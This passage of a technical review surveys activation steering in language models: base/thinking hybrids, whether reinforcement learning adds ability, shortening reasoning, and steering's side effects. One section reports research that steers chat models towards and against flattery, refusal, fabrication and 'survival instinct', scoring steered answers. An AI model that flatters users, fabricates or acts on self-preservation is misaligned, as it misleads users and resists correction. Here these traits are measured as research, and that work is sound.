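| Base | Instruct | 94% | 55% | 74% |
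| Instruct | Base | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Base | Mathematics | 36% | 32% | – |
| Mathematics | Base | 32% | 74% | – |
| Instruct | Mathematics | 21% | 5% | – |
| Mathematics | Instruct | 31% | −34% | – |

Vectors taken from one model usually helped another, though the mathematics vectors made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. Vectors from a base model worked better in the instruct model than the instruct model's vectors did in the base model. This is probably because an instruct model already presents its answers properly, so its vectors lack a correction that the base model needs. Similarly, in the OLMo experiment, the final checkpoint's weight update did not help earlier checkpoints.

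Reusing vectors saves a developer a run of reinforcement learning. But the results are weak evidence that reasoning has moved between models, because a vector that makes answers start with "To" would help any related model with the same vocabulary and the same weaknesses.

### A hybrid of two models

Venhoff and colleagues ask whether thinking models learn new kinds of reasoning step or only learn when to use steps that the base model can already perform. To find out, they built a hybrid of a base model and its thinking model:

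1. The thinking model answers about 12,000 questions on many subjects, and the researchers average its activations over each of the 430,000 sentences it writes.
2. They train a small sparse autoencoder on these averages. It has 5 to 15 directions and uses at most three for each sentence, so each direction has to represent a common type of reasoning step. A language model reads examples and names the types, such as "problem decomposition" and "answer declarations". The list of types is the taxonomy.
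3. The base model reads the thinking model's solutions to 9,794 questions, and the researchers note the tokens it would not have chosen itself. They train one category vector for each type of step, so that adding it to the base model makes those tokens more likely. A small extra network learns what coefficient to use at each token.
4. To answer a new question, both models read the text so far. If they would choose the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the type of step from the thinking model's activations, the matching vector goes into the base model, and the base model chooses the token. This rule is the disagreement gate.

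The taxonomy seems fairly robust. Five autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared 93% of their directions on average. When a person named one model's 15 types without seeing the automatic labels, 14 of the names at least partly agreed with the labels.

The researchers measured the share of the gap that the hybrid recovered:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

They tested nine pairs of models. Four of the thinking models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) series, were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Another four were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. The last column averages the recovery over GSM8K, MATH500 and 1,000 other MATH problems.

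| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% |
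| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% |

The four pairs trained by reinforcement learning recovered 76% on average, with vectors added at only 5% to 12% of tokens. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but this figure appears to include QwQ-32B. The four distilled pairs alone average 8.5%.

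The first version of the paper, from 2025, reported a recovery of up to 91% with vectors added at 12% of tokens. That was a best case and 76% is an average, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean the method got worse. The more important change is that the first version concluded that thinking models in general had learned when to use existing skills, while the later version limits this conclusion to models trained by reinforcement learning.

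Recovery also differed between easy and hard problems, which the 76% average doesn't show. The 7- and 32-billion-weight ORZ pairs recovered 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K, but only 49% to 60% on the two sets of MATH problems. The smallest pair recovered nearly all of the gap on MATH500, where the thinking model was only 9 points better than its base.

### The thinking model's part in the result

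The hybrid takes more compute than the thinking model alone, and the thinking model would almost always give better answers. The hybrid has to run the base model and also have the thinking model process every token, so that the gate can detect where the two models differ.

It also helps the base model a good deal. Suppose the base model is about to write 7 × 8 = 54, and the thinking model would write 56. The gate adds a vector at that point, and a general push towards calculation may be enough to make the base model write its second most likely answer, 56. When both models would write the correct number, the gate does nothing. The thinking model therefore acts partly as an error detector, which is a stronger role than deciding when to break a problem into parts or check a result.

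Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, used at few tokens, cannot carry enough information to produce correct answers by themselves. The amount of information alone doesn't rule this out. If vectors are used at 5% of the tokens in a 500-token answer, choosing from 15 types each time can convey up to about 100 bits, while a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10. The vectors probably don't transmit answers in code, though, because training did not teach them to.

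The researchers ran four controls on the 1.5- and 32-billion-weight ORZ pairs. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in both, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the type of step at random lowered this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model, with recoveries of −28% and −13%. Randomising both the vectors and the types also removed the whole gain. Adding the right vectors at random positions gave recoveries of −8% for the smaller pair and 28% for the larger one.

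These controls show that the directions, the types and the timing all matter. But they don't distinguish choosing when to use a skill from identifying where the base model is wrong. One way to do so would be to train a gate that takes only the base model's activations as input, not the thinking model's next token.

The researchers also prompted the models differently. They instructed the thinking models to reason step by step but gave the base models and the hybrids only the question, so that any reasoning in the hybrids would come from the vectors. This probably lowered the base scores and so widened the gap that the vectors had to close. Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% on GSM8K, below the 71.5% of the 7-billion-weight version and the 77.3% of the 14-billion-weight version. It is surely no worse at school arithmetic than the smaller models, so some of the recovery on GSM8K must again come from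 how the model presents its answers.

### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

The difference between the two kinds of training is harder to attribute to other factors. At 32 billion weights, the ORZ and distilled models share a base model and score within two points of each other on MATH500, yet the vectors gained 21 points in the ORZ pair and only 5 in the distilled pair. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches new types of reasoning step, since the student imitates a teacher that may reason in ways the base model has not learned.

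They also acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models. In the 14-billion-weight distilled pair, two types of step, restating the problem and commenting on one's own thinking, accounted for about 99% of the added vectors on MATH500. A taxonomy that puts nearly everything into two categories gives the base model little guidance, however capable it is.

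In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in models that already had some post-training. They trained one vector per layer to imitate a teacher. The vectors recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks when the teacher had been trained by reinforcement learning, but did much worse with the other teachers tested. The researchers attribute this to the distance between teacher and student, because imitating a very different teacher requires corrections that depend on the input, which a fixed vector cannot make. When the distance was large, LoRA did better than the vectors, and full training did better still.

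On this account, when recovery is low, the base model may still have a skill that a few fixed directions cannot trigger. The hybrid is more flexible than one fixed vector, because the type and coefficient vary between tokens, but it has only a few directions to choose from.

### A direction that the base model does not use

The clearest evidence against simple elicitation concerns backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B and the thinking model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. They had GPT-4o mark where the thinking model backtracked in its reasoning on 300 prompts. They then ran the base model on the same text, averaged its activations from roughly 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted its average activation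 over the whole text.

Adding this vector to the thinking model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from the thinking model's activations had a similar effect and a similar direction (cosine similarity of about 0.74). But neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. The base model represents something that precedes backtracking, but only the thinking model has learned to use it to backtrack.

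This suggests that the fine-tuning built a new mechanism on top of an existing signal. Finding a direction in a base model's activations therefore doesn't show that the base model has the corresponding skill. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. It covers a single pair of models, and the direction is often active where no backtracking follows. Counting two words also misses changes of approach that the output doesn't mark with either word, and random noise had some effect on the thinking model too.

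The finding doesn't contradict the results for reinforcement learning, because the thinking model was distilled. The hybrid of the same two models also recovered nothing. By contrast, Venhoff and colleagues show an example in which the hybrid based on Qwen2.5-32B and ORZ-32B expresses doubt about its first result, checks it and finds the correct answer. Qwen2.5-32B may already be able to check its work. Llama 3.1 8B may lack that ability, or may need a vector that nobody has found to bring it out.

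The effect of a vector can depend greatly on how the model was trained. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that can answer with or without long reasoning. The researchers took its average activations with long reasoning, subtracted those without it, and added the difference at one layer while the model was in its non-thinking mode. Accuracy on AIME problems rose from 19% to 60%, and the answers became longer. The model had already learned to reason at length, so the vector only switched that behaviour on.

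### Making a base model act as an assistant

Vectors can bring out behaviour other than reasoning. The blog post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes training vectors for Qwen3-4B-Base on sample conversations between users and an AI assistant. The smallest version has one vector for each of 36 layers, 92,000 numbers in all. Each set of vectors took between 15 minutes and about three hours to train on a single consumer graphics card.

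With the vectors, the base model answered questions, followed instructions and referred to itself as an AI assistant. On 25 short tasks graded by another language model, it scored close to the official instruct version when using the best vectors. Its main weakness was failing to stop after its own reply. With one of the better sets of vectors, it usually got through six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages as well. At three times the normal strength, the vectors tended to make it answer in Spanish.

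The post's author takes this as evidence that base models already contain what they need to act as assistants. That is plausible for a recent model, because its pretraining text probably includes many conversations with AI assistants. But the author also warns that the scores did not always match their own experience of using the vectors. The test was small and easy, too. Training used up to 20,000 conversations, and the vectors could have absorbed some of their content. As in the mathematics experiments, a small set of vectors could teach a base model to present an answer and, less reliably, to stop after it.

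### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The vector experiments would be easiest to explain if reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more likely, an effect called sharpening. Yue and colleagues found evidence for sharpening in the pass@k curves of mathematics models, where base models overtook trained ones when both were given many attempts. Later work has extended the finding, but other experimental results conflict with it.

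*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but answered correctly after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and its success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. Short training mainly fixed the format of the answers, while longer training also modestly improved the model's reasoning.

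Mathematics may be a special case, since pretraining text contains so much of it. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested tasks in which a model must take a series of actions, such as calling software tools or finding a product in an online shop. It compared 14 base models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks. The post-trained versions usually did better with one attempt per task, but in most settings the base models solved more tasks when both had 128 attempts.

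The effect was large in Gemma 4 31B. On the shopping benchmark, the base model solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. The table shows how consistently each model succeeded.

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

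Post-training made the model reliable on a quarter of the tasks and apparently unable to do many others. The base versions of larger Gemma models needed fewer attempts to catch up with their post-trained versions, about three on this benchmark for the model with 31 billion weights.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The base models got a helpful system prompt and more lenient parsing of their tool calls, which raised their average pass@32 on one benchmark from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models did worse with this help, so the researchers tested them without it. For the main results, they also switched off the post-trained models' thinking mode, which probably lowered the scores of models trained to use it. And the post-training included methods other than reinforcement learning, in proportions that the developers have not fully disclosed.

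Less varied answers alone might also explain why trained models score lower at large k. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), Yue and colleagues tested this by making the trained model's choice of tokens as random as the base model's. The gap narrowed but did not close. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the damage occurs on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and proposes a training method to preserve the ability to solve them. The method does not aim to find solutions that the base model lacks.

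By contrast, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses an artificial task in which researchers can inspect every step of a solution. The model can solve the hardest problems within the step limit only if it finds shortcuts. The base model had almost no practical chance of solving them even with 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved them reliably within 16. This is much stronger evidence of a new skill than a rise in pass@1. Some shortcuts could have been invalid steps that the reward failed to penalise, so the researchers also checked the solutions. The curriculum method of Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 on ordinary mathematics problems, but it used a teacher's solutions.

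In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that both sides can be right, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution more frequent. If it can perform each step but never combines them, it has to learn to do so. If it cannot perform some of the steps, it first needs other training. Qu cites experiments by Yuan and others in which models learned the functions f and g separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)).

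In the second situation, successes may be too rare for reinforcement learning to work. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times in each round of training. If it produces a complete solution once in 10,000 attempts, only about one round in 600 will include a success. If it produces one in 100 attempts, about one round in seven will. In Qu's tests on three small models, some could perform every step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a full solution during training. After these models were shown a modest number of combined solutions, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

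Researchers also disagree partly because they count new solutions differently. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model completes eight attempts at a problem and all of them are wrong. Requiring complete attempts sensibly excludes answers that ran out of space. But a base model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so a problem it rarely solves can be counted as one it cannot solve. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that even a gain that lasts over many more attempts does not prove that the trained model has found a strategy outside the base model's range.

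The vector studies reported average accuracy on school and competition mathematics, where base models often reach a correct solution given enough attempts. Their high recovery rates are therefore evidence mostly about the first of Qu's situations. In the second, a vector would have to make the model combine steps that it had never combined before. A direct test would be to train only steering vectors on a task like f(g(x)) and check whether the model learns the combination, as it did with full reinforcement learning.

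## Can steering improve a model that has already been trained to reason?

A vector can raise a base model's score by making it box its answers, start its reply with "To" or avoid unlikely tokens. Commercial models have already had training that corrects such problems, so a vector would have to improve something else. Outside researchers can't edit the activations of closed models, so the closest available test uses open thinking models.

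Steering could raise a thinking model's accuracy without making its answers longer. It could also keep accuracy the same with fewer tokens, which saves time and money. Or it could raise pass@k, which helps only if there is a way to pick out a correct attempt.

### More doubt, same accuracy

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for vectors that control particular habits of reasoning. They used three models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. GPT-4o labelled the parts of 500 reasoning chains in which the models backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or recalled a fact.

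For each behaviour and layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over all the text. They used gradients to estimate how much each layer's vector would change the model's next-token predictions, and chose the layer with the largest estimated effect, skipping early layers where the vectors mostly resembled individual tokens.

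On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally increased the share of text showing the behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct. They also limited each response to 1,000 tokens, which is often too few for a thinking model to finish. In their example about drawing cards, the unsteered model counts the possible hands but never reaches the probability.

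*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B to express more doubt and measured its accuracy on 400 questions, mostly school mathematics. A weak push nearly doubled the number of paragraphs expressing doubt, from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer. It made the answers 35% longer with no clear benefit to accuracy, which changed by −0.6 points (95% interval −3.5 to 2.3). A push four times as strong more than tripled the length and lowered accuracy by 5 points.

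Steering with directions from sparse autoencoders has had similar results. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that subtracting the direction for an unwanted reasoning strategy made the strategy 30% less frequent and the reasoning 14% shorter. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test on Gemma 3 12B, an instruct model, in which none of three directions that had seemed to represent reasoning raised accuracy on AIME or GPQA when strengthened. Strengthening one of them cut the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%.

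### Steering towards progress

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, tried to steer a model towards useful next steps instead of a general habit. Their method chooses a vector according to the model's current activations:

1. The model solves 200 mathematics problems. The researchers split the solutions into steps and keep the 20% of step boundaries with the highest entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
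2. At each of these boundaries, the model writes 32 alternative next steps. GPT-5.6, a much stronger OpenAI model, labels those that make clear progress and those that are wrong or unproductive.
3. For each good step, the researchers average its activations at one layer and subtract the average for the bad steps at the same boundary.
4. They sort the boundaries into 8 or 10 regions with similar activations, and group the differences within each region into 4 to 8 vectors, each scaled to length 1.
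5. On a new problem, the method acts whenever the model reaches an uncertain boundary. It finds the nearest region, picks one of its vectors at random and adds it throughout the next step, with a coefficient between 0.5 and 1.

The random choice leads separate attempts in different directions, which is meant to counter post-trained models' tendency to repeat the same approach every time.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for Qwen3 models in thinking mode. For comparison, the "temperature" column gives the scores from choosing tokens more randomly wherever the model is uncertain.

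| Weights | Pass@1, plain | Pass@1, steered | Pass@4, plain | Pass@4, temperature | Pass@4, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 49.1 | 53.1 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| 4B | 65.9 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 75.6 | 79.8 |
| 8B | 67.6 | 71.0 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| 14B | 70.6 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 84.4 |

Steering raised pass@1 by 3 to 4 points. On AIME problems, the two smaller models' answers were 3% to 4% shorter, so the extra accuracy did not come from longer reasoning. Pass@4 rose by 6 to 9 points, and the change in temperature alone accounted for about two fifths of that gain.

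The averages overstate how many more problems were solved with steering, because three of the six tests have only 30 problems each but count as much as one with 675. Given four attempts at each of the 1,537 problems, the 4-billion-weight model solved 1,255 (82%) at least once without steering and 1,302 (85%) with it. More attempts without steering might have solved some of those 47 extra problems too.

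Pass@4 is also a weak measure on two of the three tests outside mathematics. Four random guesses would include the right answer 68% of the time on GPQA's four-option questions and 94% on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. With steering, the smallest model scored 66% and 96%. Its pass@1 on GPQA, a more informative measure, rose from 37.1% to 41.2%.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right vector. When the researchers shuffled the regions so that the vectors no longer matched the model's state, the smallest model's average pass@4 over all nine tests fell by 5%, which still left about half of its gain over plain sampling. The comparisons do not include random vectors, which would show whether any small disturbance makes the attempts more varied.

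The size of the added vector is also puzzling. According to the published formula, its length is at most 1, but Vitenko found that activations at about the same layer of the same 1.7-billion-weight model had a typical length of about 900. Adding a vector about a thousandth as long as the activations would be a far weaker intervention than those in most steering experiments. The code may scale the vectors in a way that the formula omits, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

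### Computed and trained CoT Vectors

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *CoT Vectors*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to compress the effect of this reasoning into a single vector.

To compute the vector, they ran a model on questions with their answers, once with the worked reasoning in between and once without it. They averaged the difference in activations at the answer tokens over up to 3,000 examples. To train a vector instead, they gave the model only the question and answer and added the vector at one layer. They adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make the model's predictions correct and its activations similar to those it had after reading the reasoning. In both cases, they then added the vector at every token while the model reasoned about a new question.

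The table shows average accuracy over school mathematics, easy and hard competition problems, and a test of general knowledge. All the models were instructed to think step by step.

| Model | Prompt only | Computed vector | Trained vector | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.4 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 56.0 |

The trained vectors did slightly better than LoRA while training about 4,000 numbers instead of at least 10 million. They also worked at nearly every layer, whereas the computed vectors on average did worse than the prompt alone. On GSM8K, the Qwen model scored 78.2% with the computed vector at layer 6, 66.3% with it at layer 14, and 74.6% with the prompt alone.

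Wu and colleagues report each vector's score at its best layer, which favours the vectors, especially the unstable computed ones. The gain for the instruct model is small enough that the choice of layer could account for much of it. Its best GSM8K score, 78.6%, is also well below the score Lin and colleagues measured for the unedited model.

Neither of these is a thinking model with long chains of reasoning, so the results only partly answer the question. But the smaller gain for the instruct model fits the idea that post-training leaves less for a steering vector to correct.

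### Shorter reasoning from edited descriptions

VERS aims to make reasoning shorter without losing accuracy. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that translate between activations and text. The verbaliser reads one activation vector and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor turns a description back into an activation vector. Vitenko trained both for Qwen3-1.7B and used them as follows:

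1. Take one correct solution to an AIME problem and find the 35 paragraph breaks that come just before an expression of doubt, such as "Wait".
2. Have the verbaliser describe the activations at each break. The description ends with a prediction of what the model will write next.
3. Replace that prediction with a fixed sentence predicting that the solution will simply continue.
4. Have the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and subtract the original from the edited version.
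5. Scale the 35 differences to the same length and average them to get one direction, N, of length 1.

When the model answers a new question, neither the verbaliser nor the reconstructor runs. After the first 256 tokens, the method changes the activation h at every paragraph break in the reasoning to

h′ = h + α × (length of h) × N

With α = 1, the added steering vector is the same length as the activation. The table compares this setting with a prompt that asks for a concise solution without repeated calculations. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

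| Test | Unedited accuracy | VERS: tokens saved | VERS: accuracy | Prompt: tokens saved | Prompt: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 questions | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 | 34.9% | −0.09 |
| GSM8K, 322 harder questions | 63.3% | 51.0% | −0.16 | 32.1% | +2.64 |
| MATH-500 | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.05 | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| 128 competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 | – | – |

Random vectors of the same length did not shorten the answers, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. The trade-off between answer length and accuracy was worse on harder problems. On MATH-500, accuracy did not change on the easiest of the five difficulty levels and fell by 8.2 points on the hardest.

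Vitenko also mapped N into larger Qwen3 models, fitting the conversion on pairs of activations from the same text. In a model with 235 billion weights, the vector cut token use by 35% on 400 MATH problems and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The model solved 99% of those problems without steering. On the competition problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 points.

These losses may occur because the vector suppresses useful checks along with useless ones. In 1,000 ordinary solutions by the smallest model, only 1.8% of doubt episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. Most of the rest left a wrong answer wrong. A simple classifier could partly predict from the activations when a useful check was coming, but switching steering off at those points preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random points.

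Stopping the model once its answer seems settled is less accurate than continuing with VERS. In another experiment, the model reasoned until it gave the same provisional answer four times in a row. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue. Continuing with VERS used 75% fewer tokens after that point and changed accuracy by −0.3 points, though the interval runs from −3.2 to 2.7.

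The descriptions may not be essential to these results. Vitenko did not test whether the reconstructor could produce an equally good vector from handwritten sentences. A vector computed directly from activations, without any descriptions, saved fewer tokens on MATH-500 (20.1%) but also lost fewer points (1.45).

Fine-tuning can make the shorter style permanent. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on its own steered solutions used 33% fewer tokens even when it was no longer steered, and lost 0.85 points on 1,000 MATH problems. Training another copy on the shortest unsteered solutions barely shortened its answers.

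### What a 30% shorter chain buys

Suppose a model uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and solves a hard problem 10% of the time. If steering cuts each attempt to 7,000 tokens, a budget of 70,000 tokens allows ten attempts instead of seven.

| | Plain | Steered, no loss | Steered, with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Attempts | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate per attempt | 10% | 10% | 7% |
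| At least one success | 52% | 65% | 52% |

The shorter chain raises the chance of a success by 13 points if accuracy stays the same. The gain disappears if accuracy falls by 30%, the same proportion as the length.

VERS is close to that break-even point on competition problems with the smallest model. It can make about 116 attempts with the tokens that 100 plain attempts use, but its accuracy is 43% instead of 50%, so both methods give about 50 correct answers. The tradeoff between tokens and accuracy is better on easier problems, but extra attempts also help less there because the first one usually succeeds.

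A shorter chain can also help a single attempt under a strict token limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the steered attempt in the example would finish but the plain one would not.

### More samples, better prompts and longer limits

Someone who can't access a model's activations can still draw more samples, change the prompt or allow longer answers. The three main studies cover these alternatives to steering unevenly.

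| Study | More samples | Prompt | Longer token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Compared at equal numbers of samples | Seven varied prompts | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No | "Think step by step" | No |
| Vitenko | Retries after a wrong answer | Request to be concise | No |

Zhang and colleagues found that varying the prompt between attempts hardly changed pass@4, and that steering remained better than no steering as the number of samples grew. But they did not test a system that also has to choose one of the answers. A useful comparison would run the same selector on the steered and unsteered attempts and report how often it chose a correct answer in each case.

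Vitenko simulated a system that checks each answer against the known solution and retries the wrong ones. On 400 MATH problems, plain sampling used 13,084 tokens per accepted answer, and VERS at half strength used 9,688. DEER, a method that stops the reasoning when the model is confident in a trial answer, used 9,083. In real use, the solution is not known in advance, so the checker would make mistakes.

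The concise prompt saved fewer tokens than VERS but was 2.8 points more accurate on the harder questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) instead edits how models choose among their internal sub-networks for each token. These edits saved more tokens than a request for brevity in all 16 settings and matched or exceeded its accuracy in 14. They also raised AIME accuracy by 2.1 to 3.3 points in three of four models, so shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy on hard problems.

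*Nudging Hidden States* (2026) is one of the few papers to compare steering directly with sampling extra answers. It tested four models that reason about speech and other audio. In three of them, one full answer with steering was more accurate than a majority vote over three answers. But a vote over three answers is a modest baseline, and computing the steering vector also took extra runs.

None of the three main studies tests whether a higher token limit would give the same gains as steering. In the study of steering towards progress, unsteered answers to AIME problems averaged 14,000 to 16,000 tokens in the two smaller models, with a limit of 32,768. If many of the wrong answers were cut off at the limit, raising it could correct some of them without steering.

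## What do these edits cost in reliability and other abilities?

A steering vector that changes the intended behaviour may also weaken other abilities and push some answers in the wrong direction. Steering studies usually report the average change in the target behaviour, which hides both problems.

### Steering within a budget

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much steering a model tolerates before its other scores fall too far. The study applied contrastive activation addition to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It covered the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had tested, such as flattery, refusal and survival instinct, and steered both towards and against each one. This gives 56 settings. For each setting, Raj followed these steps:

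1. Choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, without looking at any other ability.
2. Try coefficients of up to 2 in steps of 0.5, and test the steered model on three protected benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text).
3. Set a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy. Reject a coefficient if, on any of the three benchmarks, the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy exceeds the permitted loss.
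4. Keep the remaining coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour. If no coefficient is both useful and within the budget, keep zero, which leaves the model unsteered.
5. Freeze the layer and the coefficient, then test the behaviour and the protected abilities on new questions.

Raj's behaviour–capability frontier is the largest behavioural change available at each permitted loss of capability. A setting held up if steering still clearly changed the behaviour on the new questions and none of the three protected scores fell by more than the permitted loss.

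| Permitted loss | Settings with steering | Held up | Share of settings with steering | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The 37.5% figure excludes the 32 settings in which the procedure applied no steering. With a budget of one point, steering was therefore usable in only about one setting in six.

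At this budget, the behavioural effect persisted in 23 of the 24 settings, but only nine stayed within the permitted loss. Across all the frozen edits, steering changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 points on new ones. Random vectors of the same length changed it by about 0.1 points.

The low figure is partly due to statistical uncertainty. Suppose steering turns 45 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right on a 1,500-question test. Accuracy stays the same, but the interval for the change in accuracy extends more than a point below zero, so the edit fails the one-point budget. Raj acknowledges that such cautious bounds may account for some of the failures. The procedure also favours strong coefficients that only just pass, and these can easily fail by a small margin on another set of questions.

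There are too few results per model to rank the models. Mistral did best with the one-point budget, where four of its five steered settings held up, compared with none of Llama 2's three. With the three-point budget, Mistral did worst, at 8 of 14, while Qwen2.5 had 12 of 14.

### Damage outside the budget

The three-point budget limits losses only on the tests it covers. Raj also tested the settings chosen under this budget on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and on predicting ordinary text, neither of which had influenced the choice of coefficient. GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the loss permitted on the protected tests. Perplexity on a standard collection of text rose by 6.63%, which means the models predicted it less well.

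The mathematics figure is rough because the test had only 64 questions, each worth 1.6 points. The fall was clearly more than chance in 14 of the 56 settings, while in the other 42 the interval included zero. Averaging over the settings doesn't remove all of this uncertainty, because they share the same questions.

Performance on mathematics may have fallen more because the model has to write out a solution with the vector acting on every token, while the protected tests only compare the probabilities of given answers. If steering caused an error at just one token in a thousand, about 14% of 150-token solutions would contain one. Thinking models write far longer solutions, so small disturbances could affect them more, though Raj did not test any.

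Stronger edits generally increased text-prediction error more. The rank correlation between an edit's relative strength and the increase in error was 0.82, where 1 would mean that ranking the settings by either measure gives the same order.

Steering one behaviour also changed others. With the added vector set to a fifth of the typical activation length, these side effects averaged 3.6 percentage points of probability when steering was applied about 42% of the way through the network, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at other depths. Three of the four models also responded best to steering between 35% and 52% of the way through, so steering at a layer with smaller side effects would probably weaken the intended effect too.

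Even the intended effect did not always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free text. Raj had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 4 without labels showing which came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
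| Refusing requests | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Making things up | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Flattery was the only trait that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering against fabrication appears to have slightly increased it, although nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings. Steering also sometimes made Llama 3.1 write without stopping, a failure that multiple-choice tests cannot reveal.

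### Why steering reverses on some inputs

Steering can improve a model's average result and still work backwards on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 datasets of questions about behaviour and personality. For each question, they measured how much the model preferred the target answer at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the results. On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, which means that the vector made the target answer less likely.

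Some of this variation came from the layout of the questions. Steering worked better when the target answer was a particular letter or word, and which one worked best differed between behaviours. This bias remained even though the researchers had balanced the examples used to compute each vector, so that the target answer was A as often as B and Yes as often as No.

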